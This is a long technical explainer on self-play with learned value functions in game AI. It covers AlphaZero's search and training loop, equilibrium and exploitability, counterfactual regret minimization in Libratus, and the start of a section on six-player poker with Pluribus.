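# How self-play with learned value functions fared in poker, StarCraft, Dota 2 and Diplomacy

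## Self-play with a learned value function, and what chess and Go gave it

Self-play trains a game-playing program on games against copies or earlier versions of itself. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) recounts that the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program in the 1950s that learned partly by playing one side against the other, and that Gerald Tesauro, also of IBM, brought a backgammon program to human expert level in a similar way in the 1990s. Such programs usually also learn a value function, which estimates the result to expect from a given situation, so the program can judge a position without playing the game out. In 2017 the London company DeepMind combined self-play and a learned value function with a deep neural network and a tree search in AlphaZero, which started from the bare rules of chess, shogi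 (Japanese chess) and Go and learned to beat a champion program at each.

Researchers have since applied this method to poker, Stratego, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy, and had to change it each time. Understanding the changes requires knowing how the original self-play loop works and which properties of chess and Go it depends on.

### The loop

AlphaZero has a single neural network that takes a position *s* and outputs a policy **p** and a value *v*. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) write this as (**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The policy gives a probability for each possible move. The value is the expected final result, with a loss counting −1, a draw 0 and a win +1. Training begins with random parameters, so both outputs are useless at first.

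Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which in AlphaZero's training meant 800 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows one path down a tree of possible continuations. At each step it takes the move with the highest *Q* + *U*, a rule from AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only predecessor described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. *Q* is the average value of the positions evaluated so far beneath that move. *U* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of earlier simulations that took it. The bonus steers early simulations towards moves with a high *P*, then shrinks as *N* grows, so later choices depend mostly on *Q*. When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once,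 and the program uses that value to update the averages of all the moves on the path.

After the last simulation, the program counts how often it tried each move from the actual position. It rescales those counts to sum to one, forming a new policy **π**, and draws its move from **π** instead of **p**. Search raised AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning three games in four. Without search, the network simply played the move it rated highest, and was slightly weaker than the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015.

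The program plays both sides like this to the end of the game, and the rules then supply the result *z*. Every position in the game becomes a training example with two targets, **π** for the policy and *z* for the value. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises errors in predicting the game's result, the second differences between the policy and the search's move probabilities, and the third large parameters, to limit overfitting. The updated network plays the next games, and the process repeats.

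Training alternates between improving the policy through search and updating the value estimates from the results of games played with the improved policy. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that search improves the policy only while the value estimates are accurate enough, and that the data for those estimates are thin. A Go game of 300 moves yields 300 policy targets but one result. That result, *z*, is determined by the rules rather than estimated by the network, which keeps the loop from merely confirming its own errors. Even games between random players end with a winner, so the first batch already provides some accurate information about the value of positions.

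AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games against itself and then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained the same network design on expert human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, and the self-taught player overtook it within a day. In chess AlphaZero trained for nine hours, on 44 million games in the 2017 run. The final match, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in 2018, ran to 1,000 games against the chess engine Stockfish: 155 wins, 6 losses, the rest draws. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. (The two ran on different kinds of hardware, so that ratio says more about how selective the search was than about how much computing it took.)

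Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo on a sabbatical, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2026 that building a strong Go program this way now costs only a few thousand dollars in rented computing.

### What the loop relies on

The network outputs one number for a position, which makes sense only if the position has a single value. Positions in chess and Go do, because both are two-player zero-sum games with perfect information. One side's gain equals the other's loss, and both players can see everything relevant on the board. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the poker program ReBeL, states that every position in such a game has a unique value for each player, which is the result if both play perfectly from there on. One player's value is the other's with the sign flipped.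 A program that knew these values exactly would need to look only one move ahead.

Chess and Go are also convenient in three practical ways. First, the games are short. Jang puts a game of Go at 250 to 300 moves, and AlphaZero's training cut off any game that ran past a set maximum. Second, simulating the rules takes little compute, which matters because a 300-move game at 800 simulations a move takes 240,000 simulations, and training takes tens of millions of games. Third, the program knows the rules perfectly. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that all the self-play successes had come "in settings where you can perfectly simulate the world".

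The final result is also unambiguous, although in Go this requires suitable rules. Human players end a game by agreeing that it is over and which stones are dead, and they play on if they disagree. Go programs train under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which score any final board mechanically.

Money and engineering can reduce the problems that arise when some of these assumptions fail. If games get longer or simulation gets slower, training costs more and the one result per game gives less information about each decision. But if positions stop having a single value, the loop trains toward the wrong target, and more computing will not correct it.

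### Equilibrium, and why it is safe for two

"Perfect play" needs a definition that still works when players hide things. The standard one is the Nash equilibrium: a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing policy alone. A best response is the policy that does best against a given, fixed policy of the others, so in an equilibrium every policy is a best response to the rest. Exploitability measures the distance from that condition. It is how much a policy loses to its best response, compared with what an equilibrium policy would lose. For a pair of policies, Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021), in *Student of Games*, average the two sides:

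exploitability(π₁, π₂) = ½ [max *u*₁(π₁′, π₂) + max *u*₂(π₁, π₂′)]

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the players' expected payoffs and each maximum runs over everything that player could do instead. At an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game the sum is zero.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum average payoff against any opponent. Suppose player 1 expects to earn *w* at equilibrium. Player 2 then expects to earn −*w* and cannot do better by switching policies. Because the payoffs sum to zero, player 1's equilibrium policy earns at least *w* on average against any opponent. By the same reasoning, player 2's equilibrium policy holds player 1 to at most *w*. Every equilibrium therefore has the same *w*, which is called the value of the game. Equilibria are also interchangeable, so if player 1 takes a policy from one and player 2 takes a policy from another,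 the pair is still an equilibrium. If the game favors neither seat, *w* is zero, and a player using an equilibrium policy does not lose on average to any opponent.

This is a large part of why self-play can work. A program that has reduced its exploitability to zero needs no information about its opponent. But this guarantee is defensive, and an equilibrium policy may win less from a weak opponent than a policy designed to exploit that opponent's mistakes.

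The argument fails with three players, even if the game stays zero-sum. Suppose three people each secretly pick heads or tails, and anyone who ends up the odd one out pays a point to each of the others. Everyone picking heads is an equilibrium, because anyone who deviates loses two points, and so is everyone picking tails. But a player who picks heads when the other two have settled on tails loses two points every round, despite following an equilibrium policy.

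It also fails for two players if the game is general-sum, meaning that both can gain or lose together. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium has both players defecting, though both would do better if both cooperated. Schmid and colleagues confine their program to two-player zero-sum games for this reason, and the proofs for ReBeL also cover only such games.

### Rock-paper-scissors at double stakes

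Hidden information leaves the guarantee standing and undermines the search instead. The smallest demonstration is a game from Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, which the ReBeL paper uses again. It is ordinary rock-paper-scissors, except that the stakes double whenever either player chooses scissors. The first player's points are:

| First player's choice | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
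|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

At equilibrium both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, each choice earns nothing:

- Rock: 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = 0
- Paper: 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0
- Scissors: 0.4 × (−2) + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0

Playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each would be a mistake in this game. The best response to that strategy is to play rock every time, which earns an average of a third of a point per game, so its exploitability is one third.

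The same game can be treated as a sequence in which the first player makes a hidden choice and then the second player chooses. If the first player searches one step ahead, as a chess program does, with perfectly accurate equilibrium values for the three positions that can follow, all three values are 0. Every policy then looks equally good. The 40/40/20 policy scores zero, and so does playing rock every time, which in a real game loses a point to any opponent who notices and plays paper. The search cannot recover the right probabilities from these values, even though they are accurate.

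Searching to the end of the game does not help if the search treats the three positions separately, as a chess search would. It then lets the second player answer rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, which gives the first player values of −1, −2 and −2. Those values imply that the first player should always choose rock, which would be correct if the second player could see the choice.

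The probabilities come from the second player's possible replies. Suppose the first player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. The second player earns 2*s* − *p* by replying with rock, *r* − 2*s* with paper and 2*p* − 2*r* with scissors. A safe policy for the first player must keep all three at zero or below, so *p* is at least 2*s*, 2*s* is at least *r*, and *r* is at least *p*. All three conditions hold only if *r* = *p* = 2*s*, which gives 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors.

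If the first player shifts ten percentage points from scissors to rock, for 50/40/10, the opponent's best reply is to play paper every time, which wins an average of 0.3 points a game. Rock was worth zero when the first player chose it 40% of the time, but it is worth −1 against that reply. Unlike in chess, the opponent can't see the move before replying and can respond only to how often the first player chooses each action. The value of an action can therefore depend on how often the player takes it. Brown and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's kind of search is unsound when information is hidden, because it isn't guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, however long it runs.

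One fix, from the 2018 paper, lets the opponent choose among several strategies where the search stops, but requires the same choice at all positions the opponent cannot tell apart. Another gives the value network both the visible situation and the probabilities of what each player may be holding.

A three-move toy is too small to show how much this matters in a large game, but Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board, suggests that it matters a good deal. The game keeps the pieces of ordinary chess, yet *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports superhuman play from search methods designed for hidden information. Unsound search can still be useful, though. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) applies AlphaZero-like search to a card game with about 2¹⁰¹ possible hidden states, far too many for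 the sound methods in DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games to list.

### Where the other games depart from chess and Go

Hidden information is the commonest departure, and it often arrives with others.

| Game | Assumptions that fail | Assumptions that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player hold'em poker | Visible position; one value per position | Two opposed players; short games; cheap rules; clear result |
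| Six-player hold'em poker | Visible position; one value per position; two players | Short games; cheap rules; clear result |
| Stratego | Visible position; one value per position; short games | Two opposed players; cheap rules; clear result |
| StarCraft II (one against one) | Visible position; one value per position; short games; cheap simulation | Two opposed players; clear result |
| Dota 2 | Visible position; one value per position; short games; cheap simulation | Opposed interests, between two teams of five; clear result |
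| Diplomacy | Two opposed players; one value per position, since all seven players commit their moves in secret and at once; cheap simulation, once players negotiate in words | Visible board; cheap rules for moving pieces |

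## Libratus: two-player poker by counterfactual regret minimization

The equilibrium guarantee still holds in two-player poker, but a position no longer has a single value. Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at the no-limit version in January 2017. It learned by self-play and searched during play, but it had no neural network, and its learning method came from game theory.

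### The game and the unit

In the version of heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em that researchers use, both players start every hand with $20,000 in chips. One puts a small blind of $50 into the pot, the other a big blind of $100, and each receives two private cards. In the first round of betting, a player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. "No-limit" means that a raise can be any size up to the chips available. The dealer then turns up three shared cards, then a fourth, then a fifth, with another round of betting after each deal. If neither player has folded after the fourth round, the better five-card hand wins the pot.

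A decision point is everything a player knows when choosing an action: the private cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. Situations that differ only in the opponent's cards belong to the same decision point. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm put the number of decision points in no-limit hold'em at 10¹⁶¹. Limit hold'em, which fixes the bet sizes and the number of raises, has about 3 × 10¹⁴.

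Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind won per hand, or mbb/g. With a $100 big blind, 1 mbb/g is ten cents a hand. A player who folded every hand would lose 750 mbb/g, and professionals often aim to win about 50 mbb/g from a weaker opponent.

### Learning from regret

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). The regret for an action is what it would have earned minus what the player's policy did earn, with the opponent's play held fixed. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) gives the example of a player who bets a dollar on rock and loses to paper. The regret is 1 for paper, which would have drawn, and 2 for scissors, which would have won.

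The program adds up these regrets over many rounds of self-play. It then uses a rule called regret matching, which gives each action a probability proportional to its cumulative regret and ignores actions whose total is negative:

σᵗ⁺¹(*a*) = *R*ᵗ(*a*)⁺ / Σ_b *R*ᵗ(*b*)⁺

Here *R*ᵗ(*a*) is the cumulative regret for action *a* after *t* iterations, and the superscript plus sign means that negative values are replaced with zero. If no action has positive cumulative regret, the program picks an action uniformly at random.

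Rock-paper-scissors with double stakes on scissors, the game from the previous section, illustrates the rule. Both players start with a uniform policy. Against a uniform opponent, rock earns 1/3 of a point on average, paper loses 1/3 and scissors breaks even. The uniform policy earns 0, so the regrets are 1/3, −1/3 and 0. Only rock has a positive total regret, so both players switch to rock.

In the second iteration both play rock and earn 0. Paper would have earned 1 and scissors would have lost 2, so the new regrets are 0, 1 and −2. Adding them to the old ones gives 1/3, 2/3 and −2, and both players move to one third rock and two thirds paper. The next few iterations go like this:

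| Iteration | Policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Cumulative regrets afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, −1/3, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3, 2/3, −2 |
| 3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | −1/3, 1, −4/3 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | −4/3, 1, 2/3 |
| 5 | 0, 3/5, 2/5 | −17/15, 1/5, 28/15 |

The policy cycles from rock to paper to scissors because each player is always responding to what the other did before. The policy in iteration 4 plays paper every time and would lose two points a game to anyone playing scissors.

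### Why the average works

The average of these policies approaches equilibrium. An action's regret is how much more the player would have earned by playing it in every iteration. Playing scissors in all *T* iterations would earn the same total as playing scissors *T* times against the average of the opponent's policies. If every action's regret is small relative to *T*, no fixed action does much better against the opponent's average than the player actually did. This limits how much a best response can win against the average policy, but not against the latest one.

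In any two-player zero-sum game, the players' actual earnings cancel, so the exploitability of the pair of average policies is half the sum of their average regrets for the best fixed policy. In the toy game both players have the same regrets, so the exploitability is the largest cumulative regret divided by *T*. After five iterations that is 28/15 divided by 5, or about 0.37, which is worse than the uniform policy's 0.33.

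The improvement comes with more iterations, and its rate follows from the regret-matching rule. Write *r*ᵗ(*a*) for the regret in iteration *t* alone. The policy weights actions by their positive cumulative regrets, and regrets always average to zero under the weights of the policy that produced them. Therefore

Σ_a *R*ᵗ⁻¹(*a*)⁺ *r*ᵗ(*a*) = 0

When the new regrets are added and the totals squared, the cross term is this sum, and it drops out:

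Σ_a (*R*ᵗ(*a*)⁺)² ≤ Σ_a (*R*ᵗ⁻¹(*a*)⁺)² + Σ_a *r*ᵗ(*a*)²

In the toy game, the last term is at most 8. After *T* iterations the sum of squares is therefore at most 8*T*, so no cumulative regret exceeds √(8*T*), and the exploitability of the average strategy is at most √8/√*T*. Ten thousand iterations guarantee an exploitability below 0.03, and halving that bound takes four times as many iterations.

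### From one decision to a whole hand of poker

Poker has a long chain of decisions, and calculating regret for every complete plan of play is hopeless, because the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of decision points. CFR keeps separate regrets at each decision point instead. To do that it needs a value for an action in the middle of a hand:

*v*ᵢ(*I*, *a*) = Σ_{h ∈ I} π₋ᵢ(*h*) *u*ᵢ(*h*, *a*)

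*I* is the decision point, and each *h* is one of the situations the player cannot tell apart there, which differ, for example, in the two cards the opponent holds. *u*ᵢ(*h*, *a*) is the player's expected payoff from taking action *a* in *h* if both players then follow their current policies. The weight π₋ᵢ(*h*) is the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to *h*, so a hand counts for more if the opponent would often have bet this way with it.

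The weight leaves out the player's own probability of getting to *I*, as if the player had deliberately steered there, which is why the value is called counterfactual. If that probability were included, a decision that the current policy avoids would get a weight of zero, and the program would never learn that avoiding it was a mistake.

The immediate regret for an action at *I* is its counterfactual value minus the average value of the actions there under the current policy. The program accumulates these regrets and applies regret matching separately at each decision point. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the individual decision points. Reducing the local regrets therefore reduces the overall regret at the same 1/√*T* rate, with a constant that grows with the size of the game. The final average policy must weight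 each iteration's policy at *I* by the probability that the player's own moves would reach *I* in that iteration.

The method learns entirely by self-play, with no human games and no knowledge of poker beyond the rules. It uses a table with a row for every decision point instead of a network like AlphaZero's.

### Limit hold'em and CFR+

The table approach was enough to solve limit hold'em. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, describe a solution they first announced in 2015. Merging equivalent situations left 1.38 × 10¹³ decision points, a thousand times more than in any game CFR had previously handled. The regrets and the policy would have filled 262 terabytes, but compression reduced this to under 11.

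They also changed the algorithm to CFR+, which resets a cumulative regret to zero whenever it falls below zero. In the toy game, scissors has a regret of −2 after the second iteration. Ordinary regret matching doesn't play it again until the fifth iteration, while CFR+ plays it in the fourth. An action that once looked bad can be played again as soon as it becomes useful, without first having to offset a large negative regret. CFR+ also goes through the whole game tree on every iteration, while most implementations of CFR sample parts of it.

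In their runs of CFR+, Bowling and colleagues found that the latest policy did better than the average policy, so they used the latest one as their solution. The standard guarantee applies to the average, but they could check their solution directly by computing a best response to it, which won only 0.986 mbb/g.

They call the game "essentially" solved because that margin is too small for a person to detect. Someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and perfectly exploiting every flaw in the strategy, would still have a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind. The solution also settled some old arguments among players. The dealer has an advantage of 88 to 90 mbb/g, and should almost never open by calling.

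### Abstraction, and a loss in 2015

No table can hold 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Programs for the no-limit game therefore solved an abstraction, a smaller game that keeps the strategic character of the original. Action abstraction allows only certain bet sizes. A $101 bet is nearly the same as a $100 bet, so the program can round one to the other. Card abstraction groups similar hands, such as a king-high flush and a queen-high flush, and the program plays them identically.

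Card abstraction discards distinctions that can decide hands between strong players. Rounding bet sizes works for $101 but much less well for $150, and an opponent can choose whatever size the abstraction handles worst.

Carnegie Mellon's earlier program Claudico played four professionals in 2015. The professionals finished $732,713 ahead after 80,000 hands. *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015) describes this result as a statistical tie. The margin works out to 91.6 mbb/g. Individual results varied widely. *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) reports that Bjorn Li won $529,033 and Jason Les lost $80,482, over 20,000 hands each.

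### The blueprint

Libratus also began with an abstraction. Brown and Sandholm call its solution the blueprint, a coarse strategy for the whole game. The abstraction included many bet sizes and did not group hands in the first two betting rounds. In the third round it grouped 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million buckets, and in the fourth it grouped 2.4 billion into 1.25 million.

The blueprint came from Monte Carlo CFR, a sampling version of CFR that Lanctot, Waugh and Zinkevich introduced in 2009 in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*. In each simulated hand, one player tries every action and updates its regrets, while the opponent samples its moves from its current policy. This takes more iterations than full CFR, but each iteration takes far less computation. Brown and Sandholm made it about three times faster by usually skipping actions with very negative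 regrets.

The blueprint has a weaker theoretical basis than the limit solution, even within its own abstraction. CFR's standard proof assumes that players forget nothing, but the buckets leave out some of the earlier cards to save space. Heymann and Lanctot proved in 2025 that an adapted form of CFR can handle games in which players forget information. In practice, Libratus followed the blueprint only early in a hand and later used it mainly to estimate how much each hand was worth.

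### Why the end of a hand can't be solved alone

When a hand reached the third betting round, Libratus built a much more detailed model of the rest of the hand and solved it during play. Chess programs do something similar when they search from the current position. This approach can go badly wrong in poker, and Brown and Sandholm (2017) use a game about a coin to explain why in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*.

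The opponent sees the result of a fair coin toss and can either sell the coin or play. Selling earns the opponent 50 cents on heads and costs 50 cents on tails. If the opponent plays, the program guesses the result. The program wins a dollar from the opponent if it guesses correctly and loses a dollar if it doesn't.

The program's best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time. The opponent then earns an average of 50 cents by playing with heads and loses an average of 50 cents by playing with tails, the same as by selling, and so averages zero overall. If the two selling prices were swapped, the program's best strategy would be to guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing stage would be unchanged. The best strategy for guessing therefore depends on what the opponent could have earned by selling, in a part of the game that play never reached.

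The simplest form of search ignores this and computes the best reply to the opponent's strategy in the blueprint. Suppose that in the blueprint the opponent plays three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. Then a coin in play is heads with probability 60%, and the best reply is to guess heads every time. An opponent who anticipates this sells every heads and plays every tails, for an average profit of 75 cents. The blueprint's own strategy is to guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeit a dollar, which is poor but gives away only 50 cents on average. The method is called unsafe because the search can make the program worse, as it does here.

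Safe subgame solving adds a choice to the problem that the program solves. Before the guessing stage, an imaginary opponent with either coin can enter the stage or take a fixed payment and leave. The payment is what the opponent could have earned with that coin against the blueprint, which is 0 for heads and 50 cents for tails. Guessing heads every time is now a bad strategy, because an opponent with tails would turn down the 50 cents and enter to win a dollar. To keep the opponent from gaining by entering with either coin, a program that never forfeits must guess heads between 50% and 75% of the time. It then gives away between 25 and 50 cents, so it does at least as well as the blueprint.

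It still falls short of the best strategy because the payments reflect the blueprint's mistakes. If the payments were instead what the opponent would earn against the best possible guessing, 50 cents with heads and minus 50 cents with tails, the only strategy left would be to guess heads 25% of the time.

Libratus estimated those better amounts from the blueprint. The resulting strategy is therefore no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the blueprint, but Brown and Sandholm proved that if every estimate is within Δ of the true value, it is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy obtainable by changing only those parts of the game.

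A coarse blueprint can give good value estimates because values are easier to approximate than strategies. In a smaller poker game that Brown and Sandholm could solve, an abstraction 0.02% of the full size produced strategies that lost 112 mbb/g in one seat and 21 in the other against the best reply. Yet the game's estimated value under that abstraction was 35 mbb/g, and the true value was about 37.

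Libratus also improved on earlier safe methods by giving less weight to hands the opponent should already have folded. A player dealt a two and a seven of different suits should fold at once, but the earlier methods defended against that hand as carefully as any other, even late in the betting. Libratus raised the imaginary opponent's exit payment for such hands by the amount lost through the mistake of playing on, which let it concentrate on hands the opponent was likely to hold.

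Brown and Sandholm measured the exploitability of these methods in three reduced games, small enough for an exact calculation:

| Method (exploitability in mbb/g) | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving is the best method in the first game but does very badly in the second, while safe solving helps in all three. The added constraints are therefore useful mainly as protection against such failures. Libratus still used unsafe solving once in each hand, when it first reached the third betting round, because this often works well and needs less preparation. The proofs do not cover that step, so the program that played the professionals had no complete guarantee.

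### Bets outside the model, and repairs overnight

Once Libratus was searching, it no longer had to round the opponent's bets. Whenever the opponent bet a size missing from the model, the program added that size and solved the rest of the hand again. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving. In a small test game, the leading rounding method lost 1,465 mbb/g to a perfect opponent, while nested safe solving lost 119. Libratus also randomly changed its own bet sizes by up to 8% from hand to hand, which forced opponents to keep adjusting.

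In the first two betting rounds, Libratus normally followed the blueprint and rounded opponents' bets to the nearest size in it. The third part of Libratus addressed this weakness. Each night during the match, a program selected three of the professionals' opening-round bet sizes, based on how often they had used each one and how far it was from the nearest size in the blueprint. It then computed responses to those exact sizes on a supercomputer. The responses that had converged well enough by morning went into the blueprint.

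The professionals' play in effect exposed gaps in Libratus's strategy. Most of the repairs were equilibrium responses that would work against anyone. Libratus mostly avoided modelling the professionals' habits to exploit them, since a player who does that becomes exploitable in turn. Some repairs did assume that the opponent favoured a particular bet size, and the program used those only while the opponent kept doing so.

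Tests against Baby Tartanian8, the leading earlier program, show how much the search contributed. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint with unlikely actions removed | +18 ± 21 |
| Nested solving, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | +59 ± 28 |
| Nested solving as in the human match | +63 ± 28 |

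Self-play alone produced a program about as good as its predecessor, Baby Tartanian8, which had beaten its closest rivals by 12 and 24 mbb/g. Adding search made the program much better. These tests did not include the overnight repairs, so they do not show how much the repairs mattered against people.

### The match of January 2017

Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in the two-player game, played a combined 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days at a casino in Pittsburgh. The prize fund was $200,000. Each player was guaranteed $20,000, and they split the other $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. This gave them a reason to play well even if Libratus was winning.

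The professionals were also free to work together. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* quotes Brown as saying that they studied and planned as a team throughout. As the match went on, they played more aggressively early in the hand. Sandholm said they wanted to avoid the late rounds, where Libratus was searching.

Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead, or 147 mbb/g, and beat each of the four professionals individually. Brown and Sandholm give a *p*-value of 0.0002, which means equally strong players would produce a result this lopsided about once in 5,000 matches. The calculation treats the hands as independent, although both sides were adapting. In their later ReBeL paper, Brown and colleagues put the standard deviation of the result at 39 mbb/g, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 70 to 225 mbb/g.

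There is strong evidence that Libratus was better than the four professionals together, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The evidence from the individual matches is much weaker. Kim, who did best, lost by 29 mbb/g with a standard deviation of about 78, so his match could easily have gone the other way. Claudico lost to the professionals by 91.6 mbb/g in 2015. If those hands varied as much as the hands in 2017, the standard deviation over 80,000 hands was about 48 mbb/g, so the loss was just under two standard deviations.

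### What Libratus shared with AlphaZero

Like AlphaZero, Libratus used self-play from a random start and searched during play. But AlphaZero's network learns from its searches, while Libratus computed its blueprint without that kind of search. Its searches during a hand improved its play in that hand but did not feed back into a general training loop.

The learned value network was missing altogether. A network can estimate the value of a position it has never seen from others like it. Libratus could generalise only by putting hands into the same bucket or rounding bets to the same size, and its designers settled most of that before learning began. (Later programs replaced CFR's table with a neural network.)

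Without such a network, Libratus could not stop a search partway and estimate what would follow. Brown and colleagues explain in their paper on depth-limited solving that every search ran to the end of the hand. This usually took too much computation before the third betting round, so Libratus relied on the blueprint until then.

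## Pluribus: six-player poker without a guarantee

Libratus depended on two properties of two-player poker that six-player poker lacks: an equilibrium policy was safe against any opponent, and by the third betting round the rest of the hand was small enough to solve. Noam Brown, by then at Facebook's AI laboratory, and Tuomas Sandholm built a six-player program anyway, Pluribus. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), they say their goal was to consistently beat elite professionals, not to reach any particular kind of equilibrium.

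### What goes wrong with more than two players

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one in games with three or more players, even zero-sum ones. The best complete algorithms can handle only a few strategies per player.

Finding an equilibrium might not help much either, as the three-player game of heads or tails showed. Each player may have a different equilibrium in mind, which is called the equilibrium selection problem. Brown and Sandholm illustrate it with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. In equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, and there are infinitely many ways to do that. Suppose three players are choosing hours on a clock face. One is thinking of 12, 4 and 8 and picks 12, another is thinking of 1, 5 and 9 and picks 5, and the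 last is thinking of 2, 6 and 10 and picks 6. Each has chosen a point from an equilibrium, but the players at 5 and 6 are only an hour apart and would rather move.

In *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013) found a family of equilibria in a simplified poker game where one player can move winnings from a second player to a third, so the second player can lose money without making any mistake.

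Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the self-play method behind Libratus, also loses its main guarantee. Regret per iteration still shrinks towards zero, so no fixed strategy would have done much better against the opponents met in training. But playing against that sequence of policies is equivalent to playing against their average only when there is one opponent. Suppose two opponents always make the same choice, heads in one round and tails in the next. Each plays heads half the time on average, but if they played those averages independently, they would match only half the time. A policy that did well against the matching pair may therefore do badly against their averages.

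### A coarse blueprint

Like Libratus, Pluribus computed its blueprint with Monte Carlo CFR. It started from random play and used no human games. The program controlled all six seats, so after each simulated hand it could calculate what one player would have won by acting differently.

The slides for Brown's doctoral thesis, *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, work through a simplified hand in which one player wins $50. At the player's last decision, another action would have won $100, so the regret for that action rises by 50. At the first decision, the other action would have led to a further choice, where the current policy loses $500 and the alternative wins $100. The regret for that alternative rises by 600, and the regret for the action that led to the choice falls by 550, because the player would have lost $500 instead of winning $50.

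That last number mostly reflects bad play later in the hand. The policy will soon learn to take the $100, but the −550 stays in the running total. Pluribus therefore used Linear CFR early in training, which gives iteration *t* a weight of *t*, so the influence of the first, nearly random iterations fades faster. In an extreme example from Brown, with three actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000, Linear CFR needs 970 iterations before it always picks the best action, while CFR+, the variant used to solve limit hold'em, needs 471,407.

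The resulting blueprint took only eight days to compute on one server, and it was very coarse. Pluribus sorted hands into 200 buckets in each betting round after the first, while Libratus had used 1.25 million in the final round. In the second round, each of Pluribus's buckets covered 6,434 different situations on average.

### Search with several continuations

Pluribus normally followed the blueprint only in the first betting round and searched in all later ones. Searching to the end of the hand, as Libratus did, quickly requires too much computation as players are added, because each one multiplies the number of possible continuations. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, call stopping the search early the most important improvement. They estimate that it cut the computation and memory needed by at least five orders of magnitude.

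A search that stops early must estimate the value of unfinished hands, and a single number is not enough when information is hidden. In rock-paper-scissors with double stakes on scissors, a search that assumed a fixed reply of 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors rated playing rock every time as acceptable.

Suppose the second player can instead choose between that mix and three distorted versions of it. Each version multiplies the probability of one action by five and rescales the rest. The version tilted towards paper plays paper 77% of the time, and always playing rock loses about 0.62 points a game against it. Policies unbalanced in other ways lose to the other two versions. Only 40/40/20 loses to none of them, so the search now finds the right policy.

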